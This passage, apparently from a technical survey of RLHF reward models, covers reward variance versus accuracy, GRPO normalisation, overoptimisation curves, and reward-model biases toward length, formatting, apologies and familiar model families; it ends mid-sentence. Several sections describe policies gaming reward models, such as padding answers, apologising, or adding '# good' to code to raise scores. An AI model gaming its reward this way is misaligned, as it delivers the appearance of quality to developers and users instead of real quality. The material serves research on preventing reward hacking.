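Variance consistently predicted how much the policy raised the reward model's own score. It predicted the true reward much less well, and with six data points, the correlations between 0.26 and 0.41 are not distinguishable from zero. The values in the third row may be low because the reward models in that setting, apart from the shrunken one, all had similar variances.

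The last row comes closest to a test of the theory. For that row, the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, so all six models had the same average variance at the start of training. The original variances still had a correlation of 0.28 with the true gain, but on-policy accuracy correlated more strongly with it.

### Public reward models

The team also trained six policies with four public reward models. The reward models' RewardBench scores, in the order of the columns below, are 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. The table gives the gains in gold reward after two epochs:

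| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned by the team | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

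For all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance, and its own score rose more during training than any other reward model's. But it never produced the largest gain in gold reward, and for four policies it produced the smallest. When the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B was trained with RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model's score rose by 0.87, about twice as much as when it was trained with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but the gold reward rose less. RM-Gemma-2B also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, between 64% and 68%, so it often trained the policies to prefer worse outputs.

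The best reward model changed with the policy, as the third theorem allows. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for one Llama policy, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for four others. But some of the differences are too small to be meaningful. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four gains are within 0.008 of one another, about as much as repeated runs vary.

Accuracy seems to predict gains better here than in the main experiment. For four of the six policies, the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy, or tied for the highest, also produced the largest gain. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score also produced the largest gain for four policies. With only four reward models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that accuracy is more useful for choosing among ordinary reward models than the negative correlations for Pythia-2.8B imply.

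### Does normalisation remove the problem?

GRPO, unlike RLOO, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the two-response example, the exact gradient is p(1 − p)g and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) · g. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation gives √(p(1 − p)). The gap g cancels out, so a gap of 0.01 trains the policy as fast as a gap of 1.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two sampled responses per prompt, GRPO keeps only which response scored higher. Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses therefore measures exactly the information the policy learns from.

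Normalisation would therefore remove the effect of shrinking the gold reward in the Pythia experiment. The factor of 0.001 multiplies both the scores and their standard deviation, so it cancels, apart from the effect of a small constant that software usually adds to avoid dividing by zero. Razin and colleagues didn't test this. They used GRPO only with the public reward models and three policies of about 1 billion parameters. The choice of reward model still mattered for Pythia-1B, where GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced a gain of 0.131 and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B only 0.067. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the four reward models did about equally well.

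But normalisation amplifies noise along with small real differences. Suppose a reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. On a prompt where the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, about 92% of the reward variance reflects real differences. If the standard deviation of true quality is 0.1, only 10% does. GRPO scales both sets of scores to the same spread, so the second prompt affects the policy as much as the first, even though most of its reward variance is error.

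*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for AI agents, proves a related result, that the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, in practice, leaving out the division by the standard deviation made the policy's responses better and more varied when training used a Bradley-Terry-style reward.

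The division seems to do less harm when a program marks answers right or wrong. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that it improved training on maths problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and made no clear difference for one with 7 billion. The program's rewards contain little noise, so the result may not carry over to learned reward models.

The original argument therefore applies only partly under GRPO. Reward gaps that are tiny but correct no longer slow training. If the gaps are small because the reward model barely distinguishes between the policy's responses, training becomes noisy instead of slow.

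### Larger steps and longer runs

Multiplying every score by 10 increases the reward variance 100-fold, but in preliminary experiments Razin and colleagues found that this didn't change the trends. They suggest this is because larger scores also amplify the noise, which dominates the estimated gradient when the variance is low. Another reason is probably that their optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant does little except weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

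Changing the learning rate didn't alter the trends either. Training became unstable when the rate was too high and extremely slow when it was too low.

High reward variance is mainly an advantage in short runs. The main runs lasted six epochs, but the correlations come from the end of the first, when the policy had seen only about half of the 8,284 training prompts because of how the software counts epochs. Over longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with accurate ones, and in some cases it may fall as the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Razin and colleagues argue that short runs are normal in RLHF, where developers often stop after a few epochs.

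They also say that accuracy remains desirable because it usually makes a reward model harder to exploit. In their experiments, policies trained with the perfectly accurate models changed less for the same benefit, with a lower KL divergence from the starting model at any given level of gold reward. A developer who limits how far the policy can move, instead of how long it trains, therefore has more reason to choose the accurate model.

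Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one for best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters. But an imperfect reward model can do worse than a less accurate one if its mistakes more often involve the top response.

### Attempts to raise the variance

Other researchers have tried to apply the first theorem. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores of the sampled responses to increase their variance without changing their average or order. The paper describes the resulting method as a more efficient form of GRPO. Since the adjustment leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, any gain in speed must come from the spacing of the scores.

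*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, and reports faster training. The paper cites the link between variance and speed, but the theorem doesn't explain this result, because noise that averages zero leaves each response's expected reward, and therefore the exact gradient, unchanged. If the speed-up is real, it must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as sampling or GRPO's normalisation.

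A safer use of reward variance is to choose training prompts. When all of a policy's responses to a prompt get the same reward, the policy can't learn which was better. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and others that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. Most of this work uses right-or-wrong rewards.

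### High variance can also end in a stall

Shang and colleagues, from the same Princeton group, raise the main challenge to reward variance as a measure. They show that a policy can start with high variance and still stop improving because the variance collapses during training.

One of their examples has five possible responses. The policy writes the best one 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and three bad ones the remaining 45%. The true rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one, so the policy's average reward is 0. Under the rule for logits given earlier, the best response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre response's logit rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is eight times as fast. The policy soon writes almost nothing but the mediocre response. Its rewards are then nearly all the same, and progress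 towards the best response stalls.

Suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response −1. The average score drops to −0.9, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while the mediocre one's falls, and the policy moves straight to the best response. The starting variance is 0.82 with the true reward and only 0.19 with the faulty one, so a developer who chose the reward with the higher variance would get slower training.

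Like the second and third theorems, this example uses a very simple policy. But Shang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two rules at once. One such rule was to start the response with a verb. If one rule was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half a point for each rule could leave the model following only the easier one. When they rewarded only responses that followed both rules, the model learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

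## Why do errors that barely lower the score matter under strong optimisation?

A benchmark averages a reward model's mistakes over a fixed set of responses, whereas training shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. If the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of response, the policy will tend to produce more of it. A mistake can therefore be too rare to noticeably affect a benchmark score and still ruin the trained policy.

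### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a reward model ranks all of a policy's responses correctly, except for one bad response in every 1,000, to which it gives the top score. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.8%. On a benchmark the size of RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, it would get about six pairs wrong, far too few to distinguish from the sampling error of about one percentage point.

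Best-of-N picks a bad response whenever at least one of the N draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. The table also gives the average quality of the chosen response, assuming that the quality of ordinary responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a bad response has a quality of −3.

| N | Chance of picking a bad response | Average quality with a perfect reward model | Average quality with this reward model |
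|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | −0.70 |

At N = 16 the error hardly matters. At N = 1,000 the chosen response is worse, on average, than one picked at random.

Reinforcement learning can amplify the error further. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Suppose β is 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, and the bad response scores 0.5 more than all the others, which score the same. The exponential then multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so a response that the starting model writes once in 1,000 attempts makes up 96% of the optimal policy's output. Real training runs usually stop well before this optimum.

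*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a real response of this kind from best-of-N sampling on maths problems. The reward model scored it higher than 99.8% of the responses. It contained many steps of detailed reasoning, but it never reached the right answer and ignored the required format.

### The overoptimisation curves

The standard measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

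The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold curves well if d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence needs no measurement, because it follows from N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

That gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The constants α and β in the formulas depend on the reward model and the method. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The lower rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

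| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors make it fall. In best-of-N, halving β doubles the largest possible gain in gold reward and lets the policy move four times as far, in KL divergence, before the gold reward starts to fall.

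The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted their later results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes to the policy, because its slope is infinite at zero change.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size and only β fell as size increased, so small and large reward models gave similar results early in training and different results later. More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass through four times as much data improved the results, but four passes through the same data did not.

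Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through model size or the amount of data. They found weak evidence for this, which is encouraging for tests on pairs. But their held-out pairs came from the policy itself, and the labels came from the same gold reward that was later used to score the result. They also measured loss, which depends on the size of the score gaps, rather than accuracy.

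### What has later work changed?

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with openly available Pythia models and a different gold reward. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Their reward models got between 60% and 75% of held-out pairs right.

The effect of the policy's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that later work on DPO and similar methods found less overoptimisation in a 6.9-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and used different training methods from the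 later work.

The main revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root in the curves with a simple selection problem. The best of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages roughly √(2 log N), and the KL divergence of best-of-N is roughly log N, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. But a reward model trained on M comparisons has information about only a limited number of responses. In their idealised model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

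σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't bring more true reward. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats.

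Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain closely followed √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact form isn't certain. They also used only best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training policies.

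Retraining the reward model on fresh responses moves the peak further out. If a developer splits a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra gain of βd · log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from ten to eleven adds only 0.10βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

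### How much of the gain survives ordinary noise?

If a reward model's errors are pure noise, its accuracy does determine how well it works. Wen and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise:

r = r* + z.

Both r* and z follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_r and σ. The correlation between the score and the true reward is then

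ρ = σ_r / √( σ_r² + σ² ).

To get the accuracy, take two random responses. Write the gap between their true rewards as √2 · σ_r · u and the gap between their noise terms as √2 · σ · v, where u and v are independent standard normal variables. If u is positive, the reward model gets the pair wrong when v is below −(σ_r/σ) · u. On a graph of u against v, the points spread equally in every direction from the centre, so the probability of any wedge is its angle divided by the full circle. The wrong pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(ρ). Therefore

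accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Wen and colleagues left the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically. Their integral gives the same answer as the formula, because substituting x = √2 · σ_r · u turns it into the probability of these two wedges. For example, when the noise is as large as the signal, the integral equals 1/4, so the accuracy is 75%. The formula also gives 75%, since ρ is then 0.707 and its arcsine is π/4.

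We can measure the gain in two sensible ways. When a response scores c points above average, its true reward is on average only ρ²c above average, and noise accounts for the rest. So ρ² is the share of the apparent gain that is real, which is the ratio Wen and colleagues used. A developer may care more about the real gain as a share of what a perfect reward model would have gained from the same N responses. That share is ρ, and it corresponds to the drop ratio from their experiments.

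| Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real (ρ²) | Share of a perfect reward model's gain (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Improving a reward model from 60% to 70% accuracy raises its share of a perfect reward model's gain by 28 percentage points, twice as much as improving it from 80% to 90%. The share of the apparent gain that is real rises by 25 points in both cases. Neither share depends on N. True reward never falls in this model, so independent normal noise can't explain the eventual fall that Gao and colleagues measured. They drew the same conclusion and attributed the fall mainly to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data.

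### Why do real reward models depart from the formula?

Wen and colleagues plotted best-of-N results for their own reward models against the theoretical curve, and some were far from it. Reward models with similar accuracy also behaved differently as N grew.

Part of the mismatch could come from how the team normalised the scores before estimating the ratio. If they gave both rewards the same variance, the expected ratio would be ρ, not ρ², which would shift the whole curve. But that shift can't explain why reward models of equal accuracy differ from one another.

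If a reward model systematically overrates a feature, a policy can learn to produce more of it, as happened with the word "python" in the arithmetic experiment. The errors then grow during training instead of averaging out.

It also matters which responses the errors affect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, compared reward models that rank most responses correctly but reverse the order of either the best ones or the worst ones. Suppose the reversed group is 30% of all responses. Only pairs with both responses in that group come out wrong, which is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of pairs, so both reward models have an accuracy of 91%. In best-of-N, the chance that the chosen response beats a random response from the starting model is:

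| N | Perfect reward model | Worst 30% reversed | Best 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 8 | 89% | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 94% | 94% | 76% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 71% |

A reward model that reverses the order of the worst responses does almost no harm, because best-of-N rarely chooses one of them, but a reward model that reverses the order of the best responses causes overoptimisation, with the gain peaking near N = 8 and then falling. The noise formula predicts that both reward models would achieve about 96% of a perfect reward model's gain.

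Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best responses correctly, even if it misjudges most of the others. That holds only if no bad response receives a top score, but in the one-in-a-thousand example, one does.

Their experiments fit the theory but don't prove it. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using lists of criteria written by GPT-4.1 as the reward. They refined some lists by comparing two responses from a strong model, and others by comparing two from a weaker one. The lists refined on strong responses were more accurate on pairs of good answers (45.8% against 42.2%, with ties counted as wrong) and slightly less accurate on pairs of weaker answers (66.7% against 67.9%). The policy trained with these lists was better, with a win rate of 36.8% on one set of general prompts, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with the other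 lists. However, the differences in accuracy are small for a test on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the final policies.

### Rare but enormous errors

Errors can also be harmful because of their size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no better than it.

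Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. An error of more than 10,000 points occurs once in a trillion responses. If a policy is trained to produce such a response once in 1,000 attempts, its average score rises by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02 nats, because the other 999 responses are unchanged. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence would let the average score rise by at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

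Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

Heavy tails don't seem to be the main problem with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although one set, from random strings of text, was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that would get extreme scores from Starling 7B-alpha. The best one scored about two points above average, but the starting model was very unlikely to write it. Training the model to produce it 1% of the time would raise average reward by about 0.02 points and add 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. Their positive result requires independent errors as well as light tails, and they say that real errors probably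 aren't independent. Systematic errors are therefore the likelier reason real reward models depart from the formula.

### Low error doesn't guarantee low regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues formalised the general argument in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on visual reward models for robots, summarises their result as showing that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable true reward. Wen and colleagues divide this gap by the range between the best and worst achievable rewards, so 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst possible.

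The one-in-a-thousand example shows how regret can be high even when average error is low. If the reward model overrates the bad response by 10 points and makes no other mistake, its average error on the starting model's responses is 0.01 points. A policy that writes only the bad response still gets the highest possible score, and its regret is close to 1. The rarer the response is in the data, the less it adds to the average error. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit both how many mistakes the reward model makes and how far the policy can move from the data.

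### How much do KL penalties and early stopping help?

A limit on KL divergence caps the damage from a rare error. If the starting model writes a bad response 0.1% of the time, a policy must move at least 0.37 nats from it to write that response 10% of the time, 2.8 nats to write it half the time and 6.9 nats to write it every time. Best-of-16 moves only 1.8 nats, but PPO often moves much further. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, some runs went past 150 nats, although much of that movement may be unrelated to the reward model's errors.

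Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that takes this movement into account. If the reward model's score has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the starting policy's responses, then for any new policy that only writes responses the starting policy could have written,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in score − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

Both gains are in standard deviations. The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Like KL divergence, it measures how far the policy has moved, but it penalises responses that were very unlikely under the starting policy much more heavily. The guarantee covers systematic errors as well as noise, because it assumes nothing about the errors beyond the correlation.

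Because the guarantee covers every kind of error, it soon runs out as optimisation increases. For normally distributed scores and a policy trained with an ordinary KL penalty, the guaranteed gain drops to zero at about 0.6 nats if ρ is 0.71, which corresponds to 75% accuracy under the noise formula. If ρ is 0.95, or 90% accuracy, it drops to zero at about 1.8 nats. The policy may well keep improving beyond that point, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A more accurate reward model therefore lets a developer optimise further with a guarantee, but still not very far.

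In practice, penalties work better than in this worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues ran RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one for training. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly to 16.8, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs.

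Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping. Training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues could prevent overoptimisation with a KL penalty alone, but the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

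Early stopping also has theoretical support. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. In the paper's small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, true reward fell under stronger optimisation in only 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This rate is weak evidence about RLHF, because a language model has far more ways to find a reward model's errors than an agent in a small grid.

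Coste and colleagues got better results by making the reward itself more conservative. They trained five copies of each reward model with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With noisy labels, this improved the final best-of-N result by up to about 75% over a single reward model and removed the decline. In PPO, the method needed only a small KL penalty of 0.01 to remove the decline. However, all five copies learned from the same data, so if they all learned to overrate the same responses, even the lowest score would be too high.

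## Which faults do the test pairs fail to reveal?

A pair of responses reveals a fault in a reward model only if the fault changes which response gets the higher score. If both responses are equally long, for example, a reward model's bonus for length doesn't change their ranking. During training, however, a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers.

### Length, formatting and stock phrases

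*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on 40,000 preference pairs, starting from Google's small Gemma 2B model, and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The model's accuracy was 76.4% when the right answer had the fancier style, 61.7% when the styles matched and 33.6% when the wrong answer had the fancier style. In this last group, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with response length. A benchmark that reported only the average accuracy, 57%, would suggest that the model is weak but would not reveal its bias toward fancier answers.

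The team then built a reward model that adds up a small number of non-negative factors, and the correlation with length fell to 0.12. But the bias towards style remained. RM-Bench's overall score is the average of the three groups, so the new model's accuracy on the hard group must be about 36%, still far below chance. Its accuracy on the easy group rose to 82.9%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 43 to about 47 points. The new model may respond less to length and more to formatting.

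Training with a reward model that has excellent benchmark scores can still make a language model's answers longer. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in the RewardBench 2 results published by Malik and colleagues. Across four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, answers became 31% to 47% longer for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 15% to 21% longer for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, rose by 8 to 11 points, but adjusting for length removed about a third of this gain. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, scores changed by at most 0.2. The chat models improved, but by less than the raw win rates indicate. Nvidia's team also saw answers grow longer with the smallest reward model it tried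 for Nemotron-Cascade.

Tests based on human votes are especially bad at revealing a reward model's bias towards longer responses. Voters share this bias, so it raises the model's accuracy on those tests.

Rewarding stock phrases can do more damage. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept doing so until the training run collapsed. This is a single case, and the paper gives no figures for the reward model's accuracy or for how often the policy apologised.

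The paper doesn't explain where the reward model got this habit either. Safety data is a plausible source, because the better response there is often a refusal that starts with "I'm sorry". The same pattern would also make the fault harder to detect in a benchmark. In RewardBench's Safety area, the better response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a bonus for apologies would favour the better response more often than the worse one. The other 250 pairs could expose a large bonus, but they make up only 8% of the benchmark. Most chat, maths and coding answers contain no apology, so the bonus would rarely affect those pairs.

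### When rewording changes the verdict

A reward model should still prefer the same response after a change that affects both responses equally and preserves their meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by applying 28 changes to the items in RewardBench. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks before and after the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or text converted to speech and back. The rest, such as renaming the variables in a program or adding a jailbreak to a dangerous request, each apply to only one kind of prompt.

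The team tested ten of the best reward models on RewardBench, seven that output a score and three generative ones. Both large and small models lost accuracy when the items were changed, sometimes falling below 50%. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place among the seven after 18 of the 28 changes.

The clearest example is RewardBench's maths pairs, in which the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution puts its answer under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so its choice must have depended on the format in at least 22% of the pairs. The original pairs can't reveal this, because the right solution always has the boxed answer. A policy trained with such a reward model could earn a higher score by boxing its answers, whether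 or not they were correct.

Some of the changes are more extreme than anything in a reward model's usual input. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the buggy one. Large average drops in accuracy therefore overstate how often ordinary rewording changes which response scores higher. But a policy might well learn to write "# good" in its code if that raised the score.

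Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models of their own on HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings. The first learned to predict the rating s of each response. The second had an additional penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )², with α = 10.

The table gives their accuracy on the original items and on the changed ones, averaged over all the changes that apply:

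| RewardBench area | Standard model, original items | Standard model, changed items | Robust model, original items | Robust model, changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's score by 5 to 12 points, depending on the area. The robust model was trained only on paraphrases, but it also performed better than the standard model under the other changes.

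On the original items, the standard model is more accurate in all four areas, so a developer using RewardBench would choose it. Yet the robust model led to better answers, both in best-of-64 sampling and when the team fine-tuned a policy on the best of 64 responses. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, chose the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. It had also written the paraphrases for training, so some of this advantage may arise because the judge and the robust model favor similar answers. The team didn't try PPO.

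Some changes hardly affected accuracy but shifted the scores a lot. If rewording shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, the shift cancels out in RLOO and GRPO. If it shifts them by different amounts, it adds noise to the training signal, and accuracy doesn't reflect this noise unless the order of the responses changes.

### A preference for familiar models

Malik and colleagues measured how much reward models favour the language model they started from. They had reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models based on Llama might rank Llama's responses highly because those responses are better, so the team compared how highly the different groups of reward models ranked the same responses. Each group ranked responses from its own base model or model family slightly higher than the other groups did,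 a statistically significant difference.

Training data had a similar effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses from Tulu, rated Tulu's responses higher than those trained on Skywork data did. But when the team separated the reward models by training data, the ratings still leaned towards responses from each reward model's own base model. The comparison can't show which ratings are accurate, since Llama-based reward models might overrate Llama's responses or the others might underrate them.

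Good benchmark design tends to keep a reward model's bias towards its own model family out of the score. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models, so the bias helps on some items and hurts on others. In each instruction-following item, all four responses come from the same model, which leaves little room for the bias to matter. This makes the comparison between reward models fairer, but a developer can't tell from the score how strong the bias is. In training, the bias would consistently reward a policy for imitating models from that family, as may have happened in the PPO runs with Llama-based reward models.

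### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes an explanation for its choice, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice itself. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of someone whose presentation went badly. One reply is sympathetic and has bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that picks the first reply because of the bullet points gets the pair right, but in training it would reward bullet points.

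The check needs a reference explanation for each pair. For pairs from RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes, the team gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the correct label and had it explain why that response was better. For HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people commented on the responses they compared, Gemini combined three people's comments into one explanation. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in the reference and judged whether the reward model's explanation named them. The combined measure counts a pair only if the verdict and the reasoning both pass:

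combined score = verdict accuracy × (1 − share of right verdicts with wrong reasons).

The difference between giving the right verdict and having the right reasons might matter when comparing generative reward models. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%, and were within a point of each other on the other two benchmarks. But 59% of RRM-32B's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B therefore gave the right verdict for the right reasons on only 30.6% of the pairs, and Qwen3-14B on 44.5%.

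Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with PPO twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. A response earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a fixed reference response and −1 if not. The reward rose in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, raising its average score on eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Responses much longer than the reference automatically got −1, so longer answers probably don't fully explain the collapse.

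Across all the reward models the team used to train policies, verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' average results, while the combined score reached 0.95. Judging by the paper's tables, there were only seven of these reward models. One is RRM-32B, two are unmodified Qwen3 models, and two are Qwen3 models that the team trained to give correct verdicts. The team trained the last two with its own method, R-Align, which gives a reward during training only if the verdict is correct and the reasoning also passes. With seven models, the 95% intervals for the correlations are about −0.53 to 0.88 for verdict accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for the combined score.

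RRM-32B also has a large effect on the comparison. These are the correlations with and without it:

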